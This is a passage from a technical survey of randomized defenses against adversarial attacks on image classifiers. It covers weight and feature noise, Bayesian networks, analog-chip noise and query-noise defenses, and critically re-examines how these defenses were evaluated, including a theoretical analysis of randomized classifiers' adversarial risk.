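Tilting the boundary matters because different draws of the weights can then be vulnerable in different directions. Parallel boundaries all share the same weak direction, which is why the one-dimensional example had no matching penny gap. A later section covers one theoretical case in which random weights remove all adversarial risk.

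Moderate noise tilts a boundary very little, however. Take a linear unit with many inputs and weights that average zero, and let the noise on each weight be $\alpha$ times the spread of the weights. An L2 attacker who must use one perturbation for all draws then achieves a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

of the effect that a separate perturbation for each draw would have. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the attacker loses half a percent. Even noise as large as the weights' own spread costs the attacker only 29%.

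### Noise on a finished network

The simplest version adds noise to the weights of a trained network without retraining it. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) tested this against adversarial images made for the noise-free network. A small amount of Gaussian noise worked well when the attack stopped just past the decision boundary, and less well as the attack pushed images further into the wrong region. Combining 10, 20 or 50 noisy copies of the network slowed this decline, but on German traffic signs a form of adversarial training did better.

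These attackers ignored the noise. When Dhillon and colleagues directly attacked a network whose weights had Gaussian noise added after training, the noise gave no robustness. Later designs therefore train the network with the noise present.

### A trained noise level for each layer

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose how much noise each layer gets. A weight $w_i$ becomes

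$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_w^2),$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer and $\alpha$ is a trained coefficient that the whole layer shares. A coefficient of 0.1 means noise one tenth as large as the weights' own spread. Since the noise grows with the weights, the network can't make it negligible by enlarging a layer, a loophole that Learn2Perturb leaves open. The same formula works for the input or the activations if $w$ stands for those values instead.

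Each coefficient starts at 0.25. Gradient descent then adjusts it along with the weights, using the derivative

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{w}_i}\,\eta_i.$$

Ordinary training drives the coefficients toward zero, for a reason that the Taylor expansion used earlier for input noise makes clear. Averaged over small weight noise, the loss is approximately

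$$L(w) + \frac{\alpha^2\sigma_w^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_w,$$

where $H_w$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. Near a minimum the loss curves upward, so the trace is positive and any noise raises the average loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss by removing the noise.

Adversarial training can reverse this incentive. Rakin and colleagues give equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on images attacked by PGD. Noise still raises the loss on clean images, but it can lower the loss on attacked ones, because a perturbation computed with earlier noise samples may not work against the next sample. Results for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 show that this works properly only if the attack used in training includes the noise.

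| Training | Largest coefficient, first five layers | Largest coefficient, other layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.004 | 0.009 | 92.11% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, attack ignores the noise | 5.856 | 0.006 | 71.00% | 18.11% |
| Adversarial, attack includes the noise | 0.771 | 0.033 | 84.89% | 45.94% |

In the second row, one layer had noise almost six times as large as its weights' spread, which Rakin and colleagues attribute to exploding gradients. The network probably still worked because its skip connections carry information around that layer. In the third row, training put nearly all the noise into the first five layers. Four of them have coefficients below 0.15, which would weaken an attack on a linear unit by about 1% or less. The fifth has a coefficient of 0.771, which would weaken it by about 21%. These percentages are only a rough guide,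 because in a real network the noise also changes which units are active.

When the noise level is set this way, training favors noise that makes the training attack fail, even if a better attack would have succeeded. The coefficients can therefore settle at a level that mainly disrupts PGD with one noise draw per step.

### Results with the noise on and off

Rakin and colleagues compared adding noise at different places in the same 20-layer network. They used a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255, without averaging over noise draws. Every network in the table had adversarial training.

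| Place of the noise | Clean, noise on | PGD, noise on | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 39.14% |
| Weights | 84.89% | 45.94% | 31.45% |
| Image only | 85.10% | 43.25% | 34.87% |
| Output of each layer | 85.22% | 43.83% | 33.93% |
| Input of each layer | 84.66% | 43.63% | 33.53% |
| Weights and outputs | 85.12% | 43.57% | 33.23% |

Weight noise did best, with a gain of 6.8 percentage points over adversarial training alone. It also raised clean accuracy by about one point. Rakin and colleagues suggest that weight noise works better because it randomizes each connection separately, rather than each unit as activation noise does.

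They also describe the method as a regularizer that makes the network itself more robust, but the results in the last column contradict this for the 20-layer network. With the noise switched off, every version was less robust than the network trained without noise, and the version with weight noise lost the most robustness. DIGN showed the same pattern with input noise. Larger networks did somewhat better with the noise off, but only the deepest, with 56 layers, beat its counterpart trained without noise (41.6% against 40.1%). With the noise on, the gain ranged from 1.4 points for 32 layers to 7.7 points for 44 layers.

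Noisy training may make the network less robust because it weakens the training attack. PGD computes each step on a different noisy copy of the network, so it finds images that do less damage, and the network learns from easier examples. That would explain why the noisy networks have higher clean accuracy and less robust weights, since adversarial training against weaker attacks usually has both effects.

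### The checklist and the attack that averages

Rakin and colleagues anticipated the objection that the noise only obfuscated gradients. They reported that their method showed none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. They addressed random search with an argument instead of a test, noting that gradient attacks already found adversarial examples once the perturbation budget increased. They also raised the number of PGD steps to 100. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps and stayed above that of adversarial training alone. They reasoned that if the robustness came from noisy gradients, more steps would eventually have broken it. But extra steps average out the noise only if the steps are small, so accuracy can level off well before the attack has found the worst perturbation.

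Popovic and colleagues used the method as their counterexample to the checklist. They trained a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned a vision transformer (DeiT-S) on all 1,000, with and without the noise. Their PGD attack used ten steps and five restarts. The version with EOT averaged 25 draws per step for the residual network and 5 for the transformer. The table shows weight noise with one coefficient per layer.

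| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The gain disappeared, and for the residual network at 4/255, an apparent advantage of 9.7 points became a deficit of 6.4. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks, including versions with activation noise and with a separate coefficient for each weight. All were less accurate than their noise-free counterparts under PGD with EOT. The noise raised clean accuracy, from 78.12% to 82.02% for the residual network trained at 4/255, which again looks like the result of training against a weaker attack.

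The size of the noisy networks' deficit is less certain than the loss of their gain. If the five restarts counted an image as fooled after a single wrong answer, the noisy networks had five chances to misclassify it by chance. But the ordinary PGD results used the same restarts, so this can't explain why averaging the gradients lowered accuracy by 4 to 16 points.

The evidence on CIFAR-10 is more favorable to the noise. Under Jeddi and colleagues' attack with 80 draws per step, parametric noise injection kept a lead of about five points over adversarial training alone. But that attack took only seven steps, and the ImageNet result is a strong reason to doubt that the lead would hold under a longer attack.

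### A distribution for every weight

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. In the usual approximation, weight $i$ is Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. To make a prediction, the network draws a complete set of weights, or averages its outputs over several sets. Learning a noise level for every weight, rather than one per layer as in parametric noise injection, doubles the number of trained parameters.

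Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adv-BNN*, combined such a network with adversarial training. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_{\mu,s}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,s^2)}\,L(w, x+\delta, y) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}.$$

PGD looks for the perturbation $\delta$, and gradient descent updates the means and standard deviations. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the learned distribution and a prior, which is a distribution chosen before training. For a prior centered on zero with standard deviation $s_0$, it equals

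$$\sum_i\left[\ln\frac{s_0}{s_i} + \frac{s_i^2+\mu_i^2}{2s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right].$$

This term keeps the noise from vanishing. As $s_i$ approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, and its gradient, about $1/s_i$ in magnitude, pushes $s_i$ back up. Jeddi and colleagues had to design a reward for this purpose, but here the term follows from the Bayesian formulation. The term in $\mu_i^2$ also penalizes large weights, which could otherwise make the noise negligible.

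On CIFAR-10, *Adv-BNN* reports an improvement of 14 percentage points over both adversarial training and random self-ensemble under PGD with a budget of 0.035, slightly more than 8/255. The improvement was larger on a subset of ImageNet.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, repeated the evaluation with an attack that averages gradients over draws of the random weights. Zimmermann averaged each prediction over 40 draws, as the original paper recommended, and increased the number of attack steps until the success rate stopped rising. Under this attack, Zimmermann found no strong evidence that the Bayesian networks were more robust than ordinary networks with adversarial training.

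Learning a distribution over weights doesn't by itself make the networks drawn from it fail in different ways. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* observes that a Bayesian network's randomness alone is not enough for robustness. It adds penalties that spread the output's sensitivity evenly over the input values and make the direction of that sensitivity vary from draw to draw, instead of relying on adversarial training to increase diversity. This is the same idea as DRIFT's penalty on similar gradients, applied to random weights instead of a few filters.

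### Random weight sampling

Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, also train a mean and a standard deviation for each random weight, but they confine the randomness to a single layer. Each value entering that layer is multiplied by its own random weight,

$$W = \mu + \sigma\delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The method worked best at the first convolution layer. When Ma and colleagues randomized the layer's filters instead, clean accuracy fell from 83.69% to 68.11% and accuracy under PGD fell from 69.27% to 55.34%. Despite its name, the successful version is therefore closer to multiplicative noise on the layer's input than to noise on the network's ordinary weights.

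Without a constraint, training shrank most of the standard deviations to nearly zero, as it did in parametric noise injection. Ma and colleagues therefore derive two limits on the sum of all the standard deviations:

- The lower limit makes it likely that two draws have gradients pointing in very different directions. It is about 1,000 in the CIFAR experiments.
- The upper limit keeps the outputs of two draws close enough for good clean accuracy. It is about 2,400.

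Training enforces the lower limit after every update. On CIFAR-10, 46% of sampled pairs of weight vectors then met the paper's requirement for low similarity, compared with none when training was unconstrained.

The white-box attack in the paper's pseudocode draws one set of random weights, runs every PGD step on that fixed network, and tests the result on a new draw. It doesn't average gradients over draws, so it is even less suited to a randomized classifier than ordinary PGD, which uses a new draw at each step. These are the results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

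| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With random weight sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84% | 83.69% |
| One gradient step | 56.70% | 66.49% |
| 20-step PGD | 52.16% | 69.48% |
| AutoAttack | 47.69% | 73.56% |

As the attacks get stronger, accuracy falls for the ordinary network but rises for the randomized one, which loses more accuracy to the single gradient step than to AutoAttack. A one-step attack outperforming an iterative one is the first warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. The problem is milder on ImageNet, where accuracy is 59.29% after ten PGD steps and 60.16% after fifty.

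This reversal occurs because the longer the attack runs on one fixed draw, the more closely the perturbation fits that draw, and the worse it may carry over to the next. In Xie and colleagues' test, the attack on a fixed set of resizing patterns overfitted in the same way. The gain of almost 26 points under AutoAttack is therefore poor evidence that random weight sampling is robust. An attack that averages over fresh draws could lower the 73.56% considerably.

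### Randomizing where a filter looks

A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness via Deformable Convolution with Stochasticity* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025), randomizes which positions a filter uses. An ordinary 3-by-3 filter multiplies its nine weights by the values at nine neighboring positions. A deformable convolution can shift each position by a learned offset. The new defense replaces the offsets with a random mask, so each draw applies the same weights to a different selection of values. This amounts to using a larger filter with zeros in random places, and in that sense it is a form of weight noise.

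The design is again meant to keep the gradients of different draws dissimilar, and it is paired with a matching form of adversarial training. Ma, Huang and colleagues report better robustness and clean accuracy than other randomized defenses, and say the method works for most vision transformers as well as convolutional networks.

Dhar and colleagues compared both methods with adversarial training on medical images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

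| Images | Adversarial training | Random weight sampling | Random deformable convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 74.2% | 84.5% | 81.7% |
| Tissue slides | 76.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Skin lesions | 54.2% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| Retinal photographs | 58.3% | 69.7% | 65.3% |

The newer method scored lower than the older one on all four datasets, although most of the differences are about as large as the reported standard deviations. Both beat adversarial training by 7 to 11 points. If Dhar and colleagues treated all the randomized methods alike, the comparison has the weakness already noted for HyCAS, which is that the attacker works against one fixed draw and the test uses another. EOT would be a better test, and it applies directly to the deformable design because the network has ordinary gradients once the mask is drawn.

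### Chips that perturb their own weights

Analog in-memory chips add unintended noise to the weights because they store each weight as the electrical conductance of tiny devices, and conductances are imprecise. Voltages represent the layer's inputs. Each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents on a shared wire add up to the weighted sum. This saves energy and time because the weights don't have to move between memory and processor.

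Engineers have long trained networks to tolerate such errors. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) adds Gaussian noise to the weights during training, following Murray's work from the 1990s. It does so because training for low-precision digital hardware doesn't prepare a network for analog chips, whose device errors are random, unlike rounding errors.

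Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, measured what this noise does to adversarial attacks on a real chip. Its memory devices use a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline, and each weight takes four of them. The noise has several sources:

- Programming noise arises when the chip stores a weight slightly wrong. The error is random, but it stays the same afterwards.
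- Read noise makes the conductance fluctuate each time the chip uses it.
- Output noise comes from the surrounding circuits and affects the weighted sum.

The researchers trained a residual network for CIFAR-10 with weight noise and put it on the chip, where it scored 84.31% on clean images, 4.11 points below the floating-point version. They then tried PGD, Square and an attack that changes a single pixel. All three attacks succeeded least often on the chip, more often on the same network in floating-point arithmetic, and most often on the original network, which was trained without weight noise.

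Two features of the test favor the chip. Lammie and colleagues made the adversarial images using a software model of the chip, so the attacker never saw its actual errors. They also measured success only on images the network had classified correctly before the attack, which leaves out the 4.11 points of clean accuracy the chip had already lost.

In simulations with one noise source switched on at a time, each set to lower clean accuracy by 5%, output noise protected better than weight noise. The suggested reason is that the effect of weight noise depends on the input. It made no difference whether the noise was drawn anew for each calculation or drawn once and kept. A network with only programming noise is deterministic once its weights are stored, so the protection in these simulations didn't depend on fresh randomness. Simulations of a much larger language model, which had to judge whether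 one sentence follows from another, also showed some added robustness.

An attacker with full access to the chip can try to recover the stored weights. Lammie and colleagues describe feeding known inputs $x_b$ to a layer, recording the noisy outputs $\tilde{y}_b$, and solving for the matrix that fits them best:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \|G x_b - \tilde{y}_b\|_2.$$

They report that attacks with this kind of access were still less effective than attacks on deterministic systems. With enough recorded inputs, though, the read noise should average out of the estimate, and the fit then recovers the programming errors along with the intended weights. The only unknown left would be the noise that changes with every calculation, and the attacker could average over that in the usual way.

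## Attackers who see only the classifier's outputs

A black-box attacker, such as a user of an online classification service, can't compute a gradient and has to infer from the classifier's outputs which changes to the image help the attack. Noise can disrupt this search even when it is far too weak to stop a white-box attack.

### Searching with scores or labels

The attacker wants to push the margin $m(x)$, the correct class's lead over its closest rival, below zero. Gradient-estimation attacks pick a random Gaussian direction $u$, query the classifier at $x$ and at $x+\mu u$, and compute

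$$\hat g = \frac{m(x+\mu u)-m(x)}{\mu}\,u,$$

where $\mu$ is the probe size. One such estimate measures the slope along a single direction, so the attack averages over many directions before it takes a PGD step. Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a standard attack of this kind.

Random search doesn't use a gradient. It tries a change to the input, keeps it if the margin falls and discards it otherwise. Square tries changes in square patches, while SignHunter flips the signs of groups of pixel changes.

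In a label-only attack, the attacker can't observe the margin. The attack typically starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, moves it toward the original image, and uses changes in the label to locate the decision boundary. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that such attacks need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks need dozens.

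### Why small noise is enough

Suppose the classifier adds independent Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$ to the input of both queries. If the margin is roughly linear near $x$, with gradient $g$, the attacker observes the difference

$$m(x+\mu u+\sigma v_1)-m(x+\sigma v_2)\approx \mu\,g^\top u+\sigma\,g^\top(v_1-v_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two noise draws. The first term is the signal, with variance $\mu^2\|g\|_2^2$. The second is noise, with variance $2\sigma^2\|g\|_2^2$. The steepness of the network cancels, which leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of

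$$\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With a probe size of 0.01 and a noise level of 0.02, the ratio is 0.125. The observed difference then has the wrong sign with probability $\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\sqrt{2}\sigma/\mu)$, which is 39%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same noise barely affects ordinary users. On the clean two-pixel image, the margin is 0.30. A probe of 0.01 typically changes the margin by about 0.04, and noise of 0.02 typically changes it by about 0.08. The noise therefore hides the probe's effect but changes the label on only about one draw in 5,000.

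In this linear approximation, the gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the image, so the noise would make no difference to an attacker with the weights. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that small noise could neutralize most of the query-based attacks they considered, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Repeating queries and enlarging probes

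The attacker can repeat both queries and average the answers. Averaging $K$ repeats divides the noise variance by $K$, so eight comparisons restore a ratio of one. That takes 16 queries instead of two, and the sign is still wrong 25% of the time. Getting it right 90% of the time takes 76 comparisons.

For gradient estimation, new directions are a better use of queries than repeats. With $N$ comparisons on an image of $d$ values, and $K$ repeats per direction, the expected squared error of the estimate is about

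$$\frac{d}{N}\left(K+\frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right)\|g\|_2^2.$$

This is lowest at $K=1$, where the attacker in the example needs nine times as many comparisons as without noise. With eight repeats, the attacker needs 16 times as many.

An attacker can use a larger probe without making more queries. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square of $\mu$, so a probe of 0.028 would restore a ratio of one. But the margin isn't linear over long distances, so a larger probe gives less information about the slope at the image. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found that raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. On CIFAR-10, however, NES almost always succeeded when probe and noise were both 0.01. They conclude that earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, overestimated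 the protection from small noise because it didn't consider larger probes.

### Random noise defense

Qin and colleagues propose random noise defense, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to each query. They prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries a gradient-estimation attack needs. The bound is proportional to $(\sigma/\mu+\sqrt{2}/2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\mu$ is the attack's probe size. When the noise level is twice the probe size, the bound is about 15 times its noise-free value.

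Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that a defense needs a lower bound on the number of queries an attack needs, because an upper bound leaves open whether the attacker could succeed with far fewer. The theorem on averaging has a similar weakness. Its bound contains a term that grows with the noise no matter how often the attacker repeats each query, so Qin and colleagues infer that averaging helps only a little. But that term comes from looseness in the proof, because an attacker with unlimited repeats sees the noise-averaged margin exactly, and averaging over noise can't increase the margin's steepest slope.

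The experiments allow the attacker 10,000 queries per image and perturbations of up to 0.05 in L-infinity norm. The table gives the share of attacks that failed on a CIFAR-10 wide residual network when the attacker chose the best probe size and averaged up to ten outputs.

| Network | Clean accuracy | NES failed | SignHunter failed | Square failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
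| Ordinary, noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned on noisy images, no noise at prediction | 91.7% | 40.7% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| Fine-tuned on noisy images, noise of 0.05 | 92.4% | 51.6% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 89.5% | 80.7% | 47.6% | 49.9% |
| Adversarially trained, noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 84.2% | 73.7% | 73.0% |

Adding noise to the ordinary network lowers clean accuracy by three points and stops few attacks. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain against NES, while noise at prediction accounts for most of the gain against the two random-search attacks. The combination with adversarial training is the most convincing result, because the noise raises accuracy against Square by about 23 points and lowers clean accuracy by only two.

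Averaging helped random search considerably even when the total number of queries stayed the same. With noise of 0.02 and 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers lowered Square's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1% and SignHunter's from 36.7% to 19.1%. NES's failure rate fell only from 48.4% to 44.3%, and on ImageNet averaging made NES slightly worse. The error formula predicts this, because the probe size of 0.001 used for NES makes the noise term 800, so it hardly matters whether $K$ is 1 or 10.

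Averaging may help Square because its usual implementation stores the lowest margin seen so far. If noise makes one stored margin too low, real improvements fail to beat it and the search stalls. Averaging the margin over several queries before storing it makes this less common.

Fu and colleagues also tested random noise defense on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended network classified correctly. After 2,500 queries by the Square attack, a wide residual network kept 1.6% accuracy without noise and 53.3% with noise of 0.02. Three modified attacks, which sometimes accept worse candidates or reverse the search direction, left accuracy at 53.1% or higher. These three are a poor test of a random defense because none of them averages repeated queries.

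### Noise on hidden features

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to a hidden layer instead. If $g_h$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to that layer's activations, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes

$$\frac{\mu^2\|g\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2\|g_h\|_2^2}.$$

Steepness no longer cancels, so the choice of layer matters. Their theorem links the chance of a wrong decision to the arctangent of the same quantities, so the protection levels off as noise increases. They also found that $\|g_h\|$ grows relative to $\|g\|$ as an image moves toward the decision boundary, which makes the attacker's search harder as it proceeds.

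The same noise reduces clean accuracy more when it is added to a layer to which the margin is more sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compare feature noise with input noise at similar accuracy losses, about one or two percentage points on ImageNet. After 10,000 queries by the Square attack, the best versions of VGG19, an older convolutional network, kept 22.2% accuracy with feature noise and 17.8% with input noise. The vision transformer DeiT kept 69.1% and 67.2%. Without noise, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero. Feature noise had a much larger advantage for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where the network kept 58.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% with input noise.

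They count an attack as successful only if the average answer is wrong. Even under this rule, averaging by the attacker removed much of the protection. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under Square:

| Attack | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries, no averaging | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 queries, ten per average | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 10,000 queries, ten per average | 13.3% | 21.1% |

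In a closely matched test without averaging, 10,000 queries still left 48.8% and 52.8%, so an evaluation that only raises the query budget can miss most of the weakness.

Noise on inputs or features can also disrupt label-only attacks, because it makes labels flip at random near the decision boundary. Against SignFlip, a label-only attack, input noise raised VGG19's accuracy from 6.4% to 86.0%, and feature noise raised it to 76.5%. But SignFlip wasn't designed for classifiers whose answers vary randomly. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) built PopSkipJump, a label-only attack that adjusts its number of queries to the noise level, and found that existing randomized defenses gave almost no extra robustness against it.

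### Noise on the scores

A service can also distort the scores it returns without changing the network. If this adds noise of standard deviation $\tau$ to the margin, the ratio is $\mu^2\|g\|_2^2/(2\tau^2)$, so the attacker does better where $\|g\|_2$ is larger. Averaging the returned scores then recovers the base classifier's scores. With input or feature noise, averaging instead recovers the noisy classifier's mean scores, which may differ from the base classifier's.

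Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise only when the highest class score is low, because an attack has to pass through low-scoring points to cross the boundary. On 100 ImageNet images, adding noise of 0.1 whenever the highest score was below 0.3 cut the NES attack's success rate at forcing a chosen label from 100% to 8%, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. The attacks ran with their default settings, so these results are only weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who adapts to the noise.

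For each query, random logit scaling, from Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the logits by the same random factor $\lambda$, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10. Logits are the last layer's scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The scaling changes the ratio of two class probabilities from $p_i/p_j$ to $(p_i/p_j)^\lambda$ but never changes the label.

Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.60, and the attacker finds a change that lowers it to 0.55. If the defense multiplies the logits by a random factor, which happens to be 0.5 on the first query and 5 on the second, the service reports 0.55 and then 0.73. The reported probability has risen, so the attacker discards a change that helped.

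Dashtbani and colleagues compared the method with other kinds of noise on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The table shows how often the Square attack succeeded when it averaged 1, 10 or 100 outputs per step. The last column comes from a separate run on fewer images.

| Defense | Clean accuracy lost, in points | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise of 0.02 | 3.4 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 84.9% |
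| Feature noise | 0.6 | 58.9% | 71.6% | 83.9% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.4 | 56.5% | 69.9% | 84.4% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 73.2% |

Scaling was the best defense throughout, but attack success rates against it also rose steeply with averaging. In another result, raising the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries increased Square's success by only about two points, which Dashtbani and colleagues see as a sign of genuine robustness. However, that attack did not average, and the last column shows how much more often attacks succeed when they do.

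A simpler attack may need no averaging at all. The factor $\lambda$ multiplies every difference between logits, so it cancels in the ratio

$$\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3},$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three highest logits. This ratio reaches zero at the decision boundary, just as the margin does, and one of AutoAttack's losses already uses it. Dashtbani and colleagues assume a service that returns the scaled logits, which would reveal the ratio in a single query. From probabilities the attacker can recover it by taking logarithms, unless a large factor has rounded the smaller ones to zero. Their adaptive attack averages the scores and doesn't test this.

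The distortion also makes the scores less reliable for honest users. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 2.7% to 4.0% with factors up to 10, and to 4.5% with factors up to 1,000.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the scaling paper, argues that attackers can defeat any of these random defenses by averaging or by making more queries. It proposes instead a deterministic distortion of the scores, which repeated queries can't average away.

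### Attacks that bypass the search

Forcing an attacker to make more queries has some practical value, because a service may charge for each query and a long series of nearly identical images is easier to detect. But the attacker needs the extra queries only while searching for a perturbation through the service.

A transfer attack is built on a similar network, so it skips this search, and the noise is tiny compared with the finished perturbation. In the two-pixel example, the classifier still labels the attacked cat "dog" on 76% of draws with noise of 0.02. Qin and colleagues exclude transferred examples from their study because attackers rarely have the target's training data, and Nguyen and colleagues leave them to future work.

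Random logit scaling can't stop a transferred example or a label-only attack, because every image keeps the label the base classifier gives it. Its adversarial risk, as formally defined, equals the base classifier's.

An attacker who obtains the weights doesn't need to compare scores either and can use PGD. In Gao and colleagues' tests, PGD still worked against input noise more than ten times as strong.

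## Whether a deterministic classifier can do as well

An attacker who has the weights can look for one perturbation that causes errors under as many draws of the noise as possible. If a single perturbation works on nearly all the vulnerable draws, randomness adds little robustness. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved an exact formula for how much it adds against the strongest possible attack. They also proved that, for any randomized two-class classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust.

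### What a random choice adds

The formula covers any mixture, meaning any classifier that picks at random among deterministic networks. A noise injection classifier is a mixture whose members are its draws. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, let $V(x,y)$ be the share of draws that the attacker can fool when each draw gets its own perturbation. Let $M(x,y)$ be the largest share that any one perturbation fools. The matching penny gap is $\pi = V - M$, and

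$$R_\epsilon(\mathbf{h}_\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\big[R_\epsilon(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\big[\pi(x,y)\big].$$

In words, the mixture's adversarial risk is the average risk of its members minus the expected gap. The proof has three steps:

1. The attacker beats a single draw on an image exactly when some perturbation within the budget fools it. Averaging over draws gives $V(x,y)$, and averaging that over images gives the members' average adversarial risk.
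2. Against the mixture, moving $x$ to $x'$ succeeds with a probability equal to the share of draws that $x'$ fools. The best attack makes this share as large as possible, which gives $M(x,y)$. Its average over images is the mixture's risk.
3. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves the expected gap.

The gap is never negative, so a mixture is always at least as robust as its members are on average. It beats its best member only if the expected gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. For two equally likely networks with risks of 0.30 and 0.40, that difference is 0.05. If noise makes most draws much worse than the base classifier, their weaknesses have to differ a lot for the mixture just to match the base classifier.

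An example with four points in the plane and an L2 budget of 1 shows a gain from randomizing. A point of class 1 at (0, 1) has probability 1/2. Three points of class 0, at (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2), have probability 1/6 each. No straight decision line has an adversarial risk below 1/3. Two mirror-image lines achieve this risk, and the attacker can fool either of them at the bottom point. However, one requires a step up and to the right and the other a step up and to the left, so no single step fools both. At that point $V$ is 1 and $M$ is 1/2, so the expected gap is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. An equal mixture of the two lines therefore has a risk of 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, which is lower than the risk of any single line.

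### From total failure to total success, and no gain at all

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also construct a case in which randomness removes all the risk. The data consist of one point at the origin, labeled 1. Each classifier has a weight vector $w$ of length $1/\epsilon$ and outputs 1 if $w^\top x < 1$ and 0 otherwise. Its boundary is a flat surface exactly $\epsilon$ from the origin, so an L2 attacker can reach it only at the point $\epsilon^2 w$. Every classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of 1.

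But the perturbation $\epsilon^2 w$ fools only the classifier with that particular $w$. If the defender draws the direction of $w$ uniformly at random in two or more dimensions, any one perturbation has zero probability of fooling the drawn classifier. Then $V$ is 1, $M$ is 0, and the mixture's risk is 0.

The advantage can persist under a larger budget. If the budget doubles, a perturbation fools every $w$ within 60 degrees of it. That is a third of the directions in a plane, but almost none in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Designers hope for this effect when they train the draws of a defense to have dissimilar gradients.

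The example is limited evidence about noise injection for two reasons. First, a classifier that always outputs 1 would also have zero risk here, but the set doesn't contain it. Second, the random weight vectors have no direction in common, unlike noisy copies of one trained network. As calculated earlier for a linear unit, an attacker still gets about 71% of the effect of separate perturbations when the weight noise is as large as the spread of the weights.

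Classifiers with parallel boundaries are the other extreme. The regions they label 1 are nested, because they come from expanding one classifier's region by different distances. If the attacker moves a point of class 0 into the smallest region within reach, the point also lies in all the larger ones, so the same perturbation fools every vulnerable classifier. $V$ therefore equals $M$ everywhere, and the mixture does exactly as well as its average member.

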